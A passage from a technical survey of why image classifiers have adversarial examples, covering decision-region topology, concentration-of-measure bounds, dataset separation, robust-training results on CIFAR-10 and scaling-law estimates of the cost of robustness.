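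The regions were connected but not convex. A random mixture of two images from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually did not. The paths to altered images are more relevant to adversarial examples. They suggest that a photograph altered to be classified as a puma belongs to the same connected region as real photographs of pumas, rather than to an isolated pocket.

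Straight paths between a real image and an adversarial one nevertheless tend to reach a higher loss than those between two real images. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) gradually blended one image into another that the network GoogLeNet assigned to the same class, and recorded the highest loss along each path. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class. The median peak was 1.79 (a probability of about 17%) over 5,000 pairs of real images, and 5.99 (about 0.25%) over 5,000 pairs of one real and one adversarial image. In their examples, they could find a path around the high loss by slightly altering the image at the peak, but with an adversarial image they had to repeat this step. They also found connections between images in untrained networks, so connectedness need not be learned.

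A connected region can still have a hole through it, like a ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for such holes. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. They took four images with the same predicted label, joined them into a loop using Fawzi and colleagues' method, and tried to fill the loop with a surface on which the label never changed. Where a patch of the surface contained a different label, they divided the patch and moved the points with that label back into the region.

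For six ImageNet classifiers, all 6,000 loops passed, 1,000 for each classifier. On CIFAR-100, all 2,000 loops passed for trained networks, compared with 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights. The random networks first needed an adjustment because they gave nearly every image the same label, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

Swaminathan and Akgün also tested their method on an artificial region with a known hole. The method left the loop around the hole unfilled when the hole's radius was at least their threshold, equivalent to half an intensity level in every colour value, but missed smaller holes. Their result for real networks is therefore evidence at that resolution, not a proof. They also stress that a boundary can pass close to natural images even when the region is connected.

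### The distance from real images to the boundary

Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary near real images is nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. They examined two networks on CIFAR-10, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. The curved directions were largely the same across images, and adversarial changes tended to align with them. Projecting adversarial changes onto 200 of these shared directions preserved about 0.6 of their length, against 0.25 for random changes. The networks were therefore much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

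Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distances from images to the decision boundary. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples. The figures below are their reported accuracies when an attacker may move an image by a given ℓ2 distance in the first direction found.

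| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.40% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.72% |

Each percentage appears to be the share of the 100 images that survive, multiplied by the network's accuracy on unaltered images. If so, at a distance of 0.25 only 2 of the 100 images survive with ordinary training, compared with 88 with adversarial training. A change of 0.25 spread evenly over all 3,072 values alters each by little more than one intensity level.

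So for these ordinarily trained networks, the boundary passes very close to real images, and in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, the ordinarily trained network's boundary lay within 0.25 of almost nine in ten images. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary. Their search may miss the nearest boundary point, so the true distances are the same as those measured or smaller.

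The constancy theorem applies equally to both networks in the table, because both use ten labels on the same cube. The difference between 2 and 88 surviving images comes from their training. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a larger network design, the training method again affected the distance and curvature of the boundary much more than the design did. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it.

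## When high dimension puts most inputs near the boundary

Arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable must show that the decision boundary passes close to most inputs, which the constancy theorem does not guarantee. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all the probability lies close to any set of moderate probability. If the distribution of a classifier's inputs has this property and no label covers more than half of them, almost every input has one with a different label nearby. The main dispute is whether the distribution of real images has this property.

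### From half a sphere to nearly all of it

The clearest case is the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with distances taken along its surface. For a set A of points on the sphere, let σ(A) be the share of the surface that A covers. Let A_ε, the ε-expansion of A, be the set of all points within ε of A. The isoperimetric inequality is the theorem that no set covering at least half the sphere has a smaller expansion than a half-sphere H. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, combine it with a known estimate for the half-sphere. If σ(A) ≥ 1/2, then

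σ(A_ε) ≥ σ(H_ε) ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

Suppose a classifier labels at most half the sphere "cat", and let A be the rest. Since A covers at least half the sphere, the inequality applies to it, whatever its shape. Any "cat" point with a robustness radius greater than ε lies outside A_ε, so such points cover at most √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.

For d = 3072, this share is about 1.3% at ε = 0.05 and about one part in seven million at ε = 0.1. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.57 apart, a quarter of the way around the sphere. In three dimensions, the formula gives 62% at ε = 0.1, which is no restriction because the "cat" region covers at most half the sphere.

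A half-sphere expands so quickly because most of the sphere lies near the half-sphere's edge, the equator. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. A random point's height above or below the equator is therefore typically about 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3072. Extending the half-sphere a short distance past the equator is enough to cover most of the other half.

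### A brightness cut through the cube

Images are points in a cube rather than on a sphere, but the earlier cut by average brightness behaves in much the same way. Its boundary consists of the images whose d values sum to d/2.

For an image drawn uniformly from the cube, each value has a variance of 1/12. The sum S therefore has a mean of d/2 and a standard deviation of √(d/12). The shortest way to the cut changes every value by the same amount, so the ℓ2 distance to it is |S − d/2|/√d. Dividing the standard deviation by √d gives

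√(d/12) / √d = 1/√12 ≈ 0.29,

and the dimension cancels. For large d the sum is approximately normal, so about 68% of the images lie within 0.29 of the cut.

The distance between random images, by contrast, grows with dimension. The squared difference between two random values averages 1/6, so two random images are about √(d/6) apart. For d = 3072 that distance is 22.6, nearly 80 times the distance of 0.29 to the cut. For a ten-megapixel colour photograph it is over 2,200, while the distance to the cut stays the same. A change of 0.29 spread evenly over 3,072 values alters each by about 1.3 intensity levels.

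### Why random noise rarely crosses the boundary

The shortest path to the cut lies along one direction among d. Noise of length r in a random direction typically moves an image only about r/√d towards or away from the cut, which for d = 3072 is under 2% of the noise's length. Noise of length 0.29 therefore moves an image about 0.005 towards or away from the cut. It changes the label of about 0.6% of random images, while a change of the same length aimed at the cut changes the label of 68%. If an image lies 0.29 from the cut, even random noise ten times that long moves it across only about once in 70 million tries.

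In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that if a point is near a flat boundary, the probability that random noise pushes it across falls exponentially with the dimension. They also compared random noise with adversarial attacks on trained networks. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they trained a separate network to tell the two classes apart. A gradient-based attack fooled these networks on about 90% of test images. For each image where the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. The figures below show how often at least one of the 2,000 changed the label.

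| Radius of the noise, as a multiple of the attack | Vulnerable CIFAR-10 test images affected |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 2.57% |
| 10 | 40.57% |

For two networks trained on ImageNet, whose images had about 49 times as many values, noise ten times as long as the attack affected only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

The 40.57% is far higher than a flat boundary would produce. If it were flat, 2,000 draws at ten times the distance should succeed on about one image in 36,000. Either the boundary bends towards the images in other directions, or the attack often missed the nearest boundary point and so overestimated the distance.

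Testing a classifier with random noise can therefore miss its vulnerability to attack almost entirely. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training with random noise greatly reduced accuracy without making the networks significantly less vulnerable. Sutton and colleagues also constructed an exception, in which the typical distance from the data to the boundary shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. Random noise then changes the label with a probability that does not vanish.

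### A small error rate on two spheres

A point can be near the boundary without being near a misclassified point. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues therefore studied the distance to the nearest misclassified point. Their artificial task was to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A boundary at radius 1.15 solves the task perfectly and gives every point on either sphere a robustness radius of 0.15.

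A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved only along the sphere found some. These errors were on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points there was 1.25 apart. In networks trained the same way in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may still have existed.

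Their theorem applies the isoperimetric inequality to the set of errors. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, with p at least 1/2, then the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√d,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The error set that stays farthest from the other points is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions even a cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, where most points are. For d = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 600,000.

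Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. In every network whose error rate they could measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the theorem permits. On this task, then, the networks' vulnerability follows from their error rate, and a differently shaped boundary with the same error rate could have made them only slightly more robust.

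The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one of the designs tested became such a classifier. It computed a weighted sum of squares, which suits the task, and after enough training all its weights were in the range that makes every classification correct. When the same design was trained on only a million points, most of its weights were outside that range. This network also made no errors on 20 million random points, but it had adversarial examples.

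The theorem depends on the sphere being equally wide in every direction, but real image data is not. MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, varies mostly along a few directions. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region far out along one of these. It contained 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the region was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. So the geometry of MNIST allows far more robustness at the same error rate.

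### The density bound on the cube

Shafahi and colleagues proved a bound for the cube that does not require any classification errors. It depends instead on how thinly each class is spread. Let U_c be the highest value of the probability density of class c, on a scale where the uniform density over the whole cube is 1. A class that evenly fills a tenth of the cube, for instance, has U_c = 10. Suppose that the classifier gives label c to at most half the cube. Then a random image from class c has a probability of at least

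1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

of being misclassified already or of lying within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with another label. The theorem as printed has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the corrected form above, which follows from the original proof.

The proof starts from normally distributed points, for which half-spaces have the smallest expansions. Applying Φ to every coordinate turns such points into uniform points of the cube. Since the slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), this map shrinks all distances by at least that factor. So if a set A in the cube has volume Φ(α), then

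volume of A_ε ≥ Φ(α + √(2π) · ε).

If A is the set of all points not labelled c, which has a volume of at least 1/2, then the safe part of the "c" region has a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The probability that an input from class c falls in that safe part is at most U_c times its volume.

Suppose ten classes were each spread evenly over a tenth of the cube. For any class whose label the classifier assigns to no more than half the cube, at least 93% of the images would be misclassified or within a distance of ε = 1 of a point with another label. At ε = 1.5, this rises to 99.9%. These bounds don't depend on the dimension, but the typical distance between two random images grows with it, so for large images these values of ε are tiny by comparison.

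The same formula holds for ℓ∞, but it gives no useful bound at the usual perturbation sizes. At ε = 8/255, exp(−πε²)/(2πε) is about 5, so the bound is negative. A better proof could not remove this weakness altogether, because the slab around the cut at x₁ = 1/2 takes up only 6.3% of the cube at this size. A separate theorem covers attacks that change only a few values but may change them completely. With the same ten evenly spread classes and d = 3072, such an attack can succeed on over 98% of the images by changing at most 150 values.

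At ε = 0.5, the usual ℓ2 perturbation size for CIFAR-10, the bound is positive only if U_c is below about 6.9. This is a severe condition, because it requires the class to fill at least a seventh of the cube. If the images of a class merely avoid the top 1% of the range in each of the 3,072 values, they fit into a volume of 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even if they were spread evenly over that volume, the bound would not become positive until ε reached about 3.

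Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Networks trained in the ordinary way were easier to fool on the larger images. However, the best robustness any classifier can achieve is essentially unchanged, because a classifier for one size can handle the other after resizing. Doubling the side of the image only doubles the ℓ2 length of a given change. After adversarial training, the measured robustness followed this pattern. The density bound is consistent with this result because the enlarged digits have the same few degrees of freedom in a much bigger cube, so U_c grows as fast as the bound's other factor shrinks.

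Shafahi and colleagues then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 images of almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U_c, but they did not measure U_c. They concluded that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the distance used.

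### Images from a smooth generator

A density on the cube describes photographs poorly if they occupy only a thin, curved part of it. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a generator g turns a latent vector z, made up of k independent standard normal numbers, into an image g(z). The generator must be smooth, for instance Lipschitz in ℓ2 with constant L, so that a small change to z changes the image only a little.

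Concentration now takes place among the latent vectors, and k plays the part of the dimension. The isoperimetric inequality for normal variables shows that most latent vectors lie near one whose image has another label. Moving z by at most η/L moves the image by at most η. If no label has a probability above 1/2, it follows that

P(some image with another label lies within η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

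At η = 2L the right-hand side is about 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of the images. If we scale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, about √k, and L = 1, then a change of 2L is about 20% of the average image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The nearby image is also a possible output of the generator, so the result does not rely on inputs far from the data.

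In their 2018 experiments, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with k = 100 on CIFAR-10. By their theorem, changing an image by at most 10% of its length is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images, whatever the classifier. When the changed image did not have to be one the generator could produce, a change of about 0.02% was enough for two ordinarily trained networks and 0.2% for one with adversarial training. On photographs of house numbers, the theorem's figure was 36%, and the networks' figures were between 0.4% and 1.4%. The theorem therefore allows far more robust classifiers and does not explain most of these networks' fragility.

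They also found that, under their assumptions and with a generator that stretches all distances equally, the most robust classifier has a flat boundary in latent space and meets the general bound exactly. That boundary can still be highly curved in image space. A classifier that divides latent space into a checkerboard of many separate regions is much more fragile, because almost every point lies near an edge.

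### Counting image files

The chain version of the constancy theorem shows that some neighbouring pair of image files must have different labels. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) obtains a result about nearly all files by counting them, without using continuity or connectedness. The files have n by n pixels, h colour channels and a fixed number of bits per value, and two files are neighbours if they differ in exactly one value. Any set containing at most half of the files has many neighbours outside it, which is again an isoperimetric inequality.

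If a label covers some files but no more than half of them, then for every c > 0, the share of its files that keep their label under every change to at most 2 + c√h · n values is less than 2 · exp(−2c²). Here n is the side of the image in pixels and h is the number of colour channels, so n = 32 and h = 3 for CIFAR-10 files. With c = 1.5, more than 97% of the files with that label can be given a different label by changing at most 85 of their 3,072 values. This limit grows with the side of the image, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the values, whose number grows with the area. For colour images of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels, the same c gives a limit of about 7,800 changes out of 27 million values.

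These changes may be large, for example from black to white. A second theorem gives a bound for ℓ2 distance that depends on the number of bits. For 8-bit CIFAR-10 files, it implies that more than 97% of the files with the label are within about 3.4 of a file with another label. Dai and Gifford also show that no theorem about all classifiers could give a bound on the number of changed values that grows more slowly than n. Their example is the brightness cut, which remains robust for a fixed share of files when the number of changed values is a small enough multiple of n.

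The result also applies to human judgement. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels each file shown on a monitor or leaves it unlabelled, and who remembers past answers so that a repeated file gets the same one. Most files look like static, so the person presumably labels at most half of them. A small change can then turn most of the labelled files into files that the person would not label. Dai and Gifford connect this with line drawings, in which a few changed pixels can carry a meaning. In their illustration, a faint outline adds a parachute both to a photograph and to an image of random noise.

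However, the theorem gives every possible file equal weight. Most files that a person would label could be barely recognizable shapes in static, and photographs could all be among the small fraction that are robust. The theorem therefore does not show that changing a few values would make a typical photograph meaningless to people.

The application to human vision also shows a limit of the other theorems about every classifier. They also apply to the reference labelling if its classes meet the same conditions. If the bound puts nearly every image within ε of a label change for any such labelling, then the correct label also changes within ε of nearly every image. Truth proximity then fails at that size, so the bound does not imply that a classifier makes any mistakes. Fawzi and colleagues instead conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth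 generator with a very large number of latent dimensions.

Concentration can show that most inputs are near genuine mistakes only if we start with a set of mistakes, as Gilmer and colleagues did. If images uniformly fill a cube and errors occupy a thousandth of its volume, half of all images are within a distance of 1.3 of an error, and more than 99% are within 2.3. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a more general proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues, which covers any data distribution that concentrates strongly enough but also applies only to classifiers that already make some errors.

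### Classes that fill almost none of the cube

The usual reply to all these bounds is that real classes are not spread evenly over the input space. If images filled a cube uniformly, most cat images would be near the boundary of the "cat" region, because most of the region's volume is there. If actual photographs of cats occupy only a tiny part of that region, they can all be far from the boundary.

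Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use this term for a class with nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. The required rate of shrinkage depends on the permitted change. The condition is plausible because a robust class has to fit almost entirely inside the safe part of its label's region. By the cube inequality, that part shrinks exponentially with d if ε grows in proportion to √d, as the cube's diagonal does. Localization is not sufficient, since two localized classes can still touch, and Pal and colleagues' proof that a robust classifier exists also requires the classes to be well separated.

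Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization in three collections: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. They reduced the images to several sizes and enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. Their measure is

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d,

so a class with a larger λ fills a smaller part of the space. The table gives the average over the classes.

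| Collection | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

Even the smallest average, 0.80 at d = 3072, corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. The density U_c must then be at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, and the bound by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random points of the cube. An ε of 28 is a mean squared change per value of about 0.25, while the attacks in the study typically needed only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ or less.

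These volumes are probably underestimates. Each class had far fewer images than the measurement needs, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, compressing and otherwise altering the originals. They present the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample. Altered copies of a few hundred photographs vary less than the same number of new photographs would, and a box around a sample can miss part of the class. But the bound requires a class to fill about a seventh of the cube at ε = 0.5, and the measured volumes are a thousand orders of magnitude smaller, which is too large a gap for any plausible correction to close.

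Localization did not make the networks in the study robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 of them on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, combining four architectures with ordinary training, adversarial training and two methods that clean up the input. For each network, they looked for the smallest mean squared change per value that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change tended to shrink as the images grew, even though the classes became more localized.

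The trend depends partly on how the change is measured. A 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, so if the mean squared change falls tenfold, the ℓ2 length of the change roughly doubles. The ℓ2 length of the whole image grows about sixfold, so the change does become smaller relative to the image.

Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more change than forcing any wrong label, and the difference narrowed as the images got larger. Concentration would predict this if inputs filled the cube uniformly. There, reaching a label region with a thousandth of the volume requires at most about 1.2 more ℓ2 distance than reaching one with half the volume, in any dimension. But the prediction assumes that inputs are spread out, which the volume measurements contradict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore leave open whether the vulnerability comes from the combination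 of high-dimensional geometry and real data or from the networks' architecture.

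## Inputs confined to separated sets

The constancy theorem applies when a classifier must be stable at every point of the cube, including static and blends that no camera produces. A weaker requirement is stability around inputs that can occur. These form the support of the data distribution, the smallest closed set with probability 1. If the support consists of separate pieces, the decision boundary can run through the gaps, as in the earlier two-interval example. An attacker can still choose inputs outside the support, so the robustness radius at a photograph depends on all nearby points of the cube.

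### A classifier built from distances

Suppose that two classes occupy the sets A and B, and that every point of A is at least 2r from every point of B. Let d(x, A) be the distance from x to A, meaning the greatest lower bound of the distances from x to the points of A. The score

g(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A))/2

is positive where x is nearer to A and negative where it is nearer to B. The classifier chooses A where the score is positive and B elsewhere.

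This score has Lipschitz constant 1. One way to get from x to A is to go through x′, so d(x, A) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, A). The same holds with x and x′ exchanged, so d(x, A) and d(x′, A) differ by at most d(x, x′). The same bound applies to the distance to B. Even if the two distances change in opposite directions, their difference changes by at most 2 · d(x, x′), and the score by at most d(x, x′).

At a point a of A, d(a, A) = 0 and d(a, B) ≥ 2r, so the score g(a) is at least r. The robustness radius is at least the absolute value of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant, so it is also at least r. At a point of B, the score is at most −r, so the radius is again at least r.

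The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and any other distance. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the separation of 2r is also necessary. If a and b were less than 2r apart, their midpoint would be closer than r to both, and a classifier that was correct at both points and robust within radius r of each would have to give the midpoint two labels.

For example, take images with only two grey pixels, which are points in a square. Let A consist of (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), and let B consist of (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The ℓ2 distances are as follows.

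| Point | Class | Distance to the other class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | B | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | B | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The separation is 0.5, so every point in A and B has a radius of at least 0.25, and two of them have a radius of at least 0.4. The classifier also labels points outside both sets. The point (0.4, 0.5) is 0.3 from A and 0.4 from B, so it gets the label A with a score of 0.05. Its true radius is 0.07, slightly more than the score guarantees. In ℓ∞ the same two sets are 0.4 apart, so the guaranteed radius for their points falls to 0.2.

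With more than two classes, the classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If x belongs to a class and x′ is less than r from x, then x′ is less than r from that class and more than r from all the others. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved this version and asked whether real image collections meet its separation condition.

### How far apart image datasets are

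Yang and colleagues searched four image datasets for the closest pairs with different labels, measuring distance in ℓ∞: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. They compared training images with each other and test images with training images.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual ε |
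|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Robustness to changes of size ε requires a separation of 2ε, and all eight distances exceed that. For CIFAR-10, half of the 0.212 distance is 27 intensity levels, so a distance classifier built from the training images gives each of those images the same label under any change of less than 27 levels. The benchmark allows the attacker to change the image by only eight levels.

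The table leaves out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images from SVHN, including a photograph that appeared twice, once labelled 1 and once 5. From Restricted ImageNet, they removed two noisy images and three duplicated ones whose copies were labelled "cat" and "dog". No classifier can be right on both copies of such an image, even without an attacker.

The separation of a finite dataset is weaker evidence than it looks, as another of their measurements shows. When they labelled the CIFAR-10 images at random, the smallest distances between differently labelled images fell to 0.125 and 0.098, both still above 2ε = 0.063. A classifier that is robust at 8/255 on the training images therefore exists even for random labels, although it would be useless on new images. At this scale, the separation mostly reflects how thinly 50,000 images are scattered through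 3,072 dimensions.

On average, too, a test image was hardly farther from the nearest training image of another class than from the nearest training image of any class. The average distance to the nearest training image with a different label was 0.479 with real labels and 0.475 with random ones. A random label differs nine times in ten, so the second figure is close to the average distance to the nearest training image of any class.

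The smallest distance can also only shrink as a collection grows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that the whole distribution is separated, but argue that close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain none. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are independent draws, the chance that a new image lies within 0.22 of a differently labelled training image is probably below 0.03%. But this estimate only concerns distances to the 50,000 training images. A new frog photograph could be far from every truck in the training set and still be close to a truck photograph that nobody has collected.

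### What trained networks achieve

Yang and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods and attacked them with changes of up to 0.031. One method, TRADES, penalises a network when its scores change within the permitted distance. They also tried adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on peculiarities of the training images.

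| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

Adversarial training made the network robust at most of its training images, but at fewer than half of the new ones. Dropout narrowed this difference for both TRADES and plain adversarial training, but with plain adversarial training it also slightly lowered accuracy on attacked test images.

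To check that an ordinary network can be robust on the test images at all, they also trained one with access to those images, and it reached 99.99% accuracy on attacked versions of them. They concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such data, and that the conflict seen in practice comes from the training methods. They recommended combining smoother scores with techniques for better generalisation, and redesigning architectures and optimisation methods developed for accuracy alone.

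Robust accuracy on new images has since risen well above those figures. The leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks with and without access to a network's internals. The most robust of the 98 catalogued CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison at 8/255 classifies 75.28% of the test images correctly under attack. It uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024) that modifies a network's internal features after training. The technique accounts for little of the robustness, since it raised the accuracy of a network of the same architecture from 76.36% to 78.21% in a test with a single 50-step attack.

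That record model is right on 93.6% of unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. On average, the 98 models score 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under attack. Bunzel also found them 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

The best model still fails on about a quarter of the test images, although the proof-of-concept network was robust on nearly all of them. Neither the connectedness of the cube nor the distances between the images in the dataset can explain this failure. Most of the problem is learning a rule from the training images that remains robust on new ones. The benchmark may account for a smaller part, because people no longer see some of the altered images as fitting their original label.

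### The cost in computation, network size and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and varied the quality of the images. To the results they fitted a formula of the form

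loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. In their formula, B and E depend on the quality of the images.

Their best network, trained on 300 million artificial images using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. They estimate that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, and that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human accuracy, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. That estimate is a very long extrapolation and assumes that training methods and architectures stay as they are.

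Robustness may be difficult partly because of the size of network that a robust boundary requires. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that for two separated classes, a network with N · d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can be robust at all N training points. The theorem covers robustness radii below a quarter of the separation. For CIFAR-10, that limit is 0.053, which is above 8/255. N · d is about 154 million, and networks of that size are already in use.

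Robustness on the whole support can require a far more complex boundary than accuracy does. Suppose points lie at equal intervals along a horizontal line in the plane, except that each is shifted up or down by 0.001. Points above the line belong to A and points below it to B. The line labels every point correctly, but each point has a radius of only 0.001. To give every point a radius close to half the spacing, the boundary has to weave between the points according to their sequence of labels.

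In d dimensions, Li and colleagues use a grid of K^(d−1) points, where K is 1 divided by the separation, rounded down. The points can be labeled in any pattern. A network architecture that can classify every pattern robustly must be able to produce so many different boundaries that its number of parameters has to grow exponentially with d. This holds even if a small share of errors is allowed. Without the robustness requirement, a hyperplane is enough for every pattern.

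This result describes the worst case. With the separation of CIFAR-10, K is 4 and the grid has about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ points, so the grid is little like any collection of photographs. If the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension k and some further conditions hold, a number of parameters roughly exponential in k is enough. Some data on such surfaces also require exponential growth in k. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about ten dimensions are enough to describe MNIST digits.

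They conjecture that robust accuracy on new images is low because practical networks have limited expressive power, while Yang and colleagues blame training methods. The network trained on the test images does not show which explanation is right, because it had to fit only a finite set, for which the theory also requires only a moderately sized network. The grid does not show this either, since nobody has to classify images with arbitrary labels.

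The need for data is easier to calculate for the distance classifier. Suppose that it knows only a sample from each class, and that every point of a class lies within s of a sample point of the same class. Let x belong to A and let x′ be at distance t from x. Then x′ is at most t + s from the sample of A and at least 2r − t from the sample of B. Its label is correct whenever t + s < 2r − t, so

robustness radius at x ≥ r − s/2.

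Labeling unaltered inputs correctly requires only s < 2r, but this bound guarantees a radius of ε only if s ≤ 2(r − ε). If the whole CIFAR-10 distribution were as separated as its training set, s would have to be below 0.212 for accuracy and at most 0.149 for robustness at 8/255. The number of sample points needed grows roughly as (1/s)^k on a k-dimensional support, so the smaller s requires about 33 times as many points for k = 10 and over a thousand times as many for k = 20.

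The real training set is much too sparse for either guarantee, since the average test image is about 0.47 from its nearest neighbour. Networks that succeed on new images must therefore use regularities other than closeness in pixel values. It is harder to say whether every learning method needs more data for robustness, but Li and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness requires more data than accuracy alone in some settings. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasises the amount of training data, and argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

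### Whether natural images form separate sets

An image is in the support of a distribution if images within any given distance of it have a nonzero probability, however small, of occurring. The support is therefore very sensitive to rare images. If a camera adds normally distributed noise to each colour value, every point of the cube is in the support, because noise of any size is possible. The support is then the whole cube, which is connected, so the constancy theorem applies to all of it.

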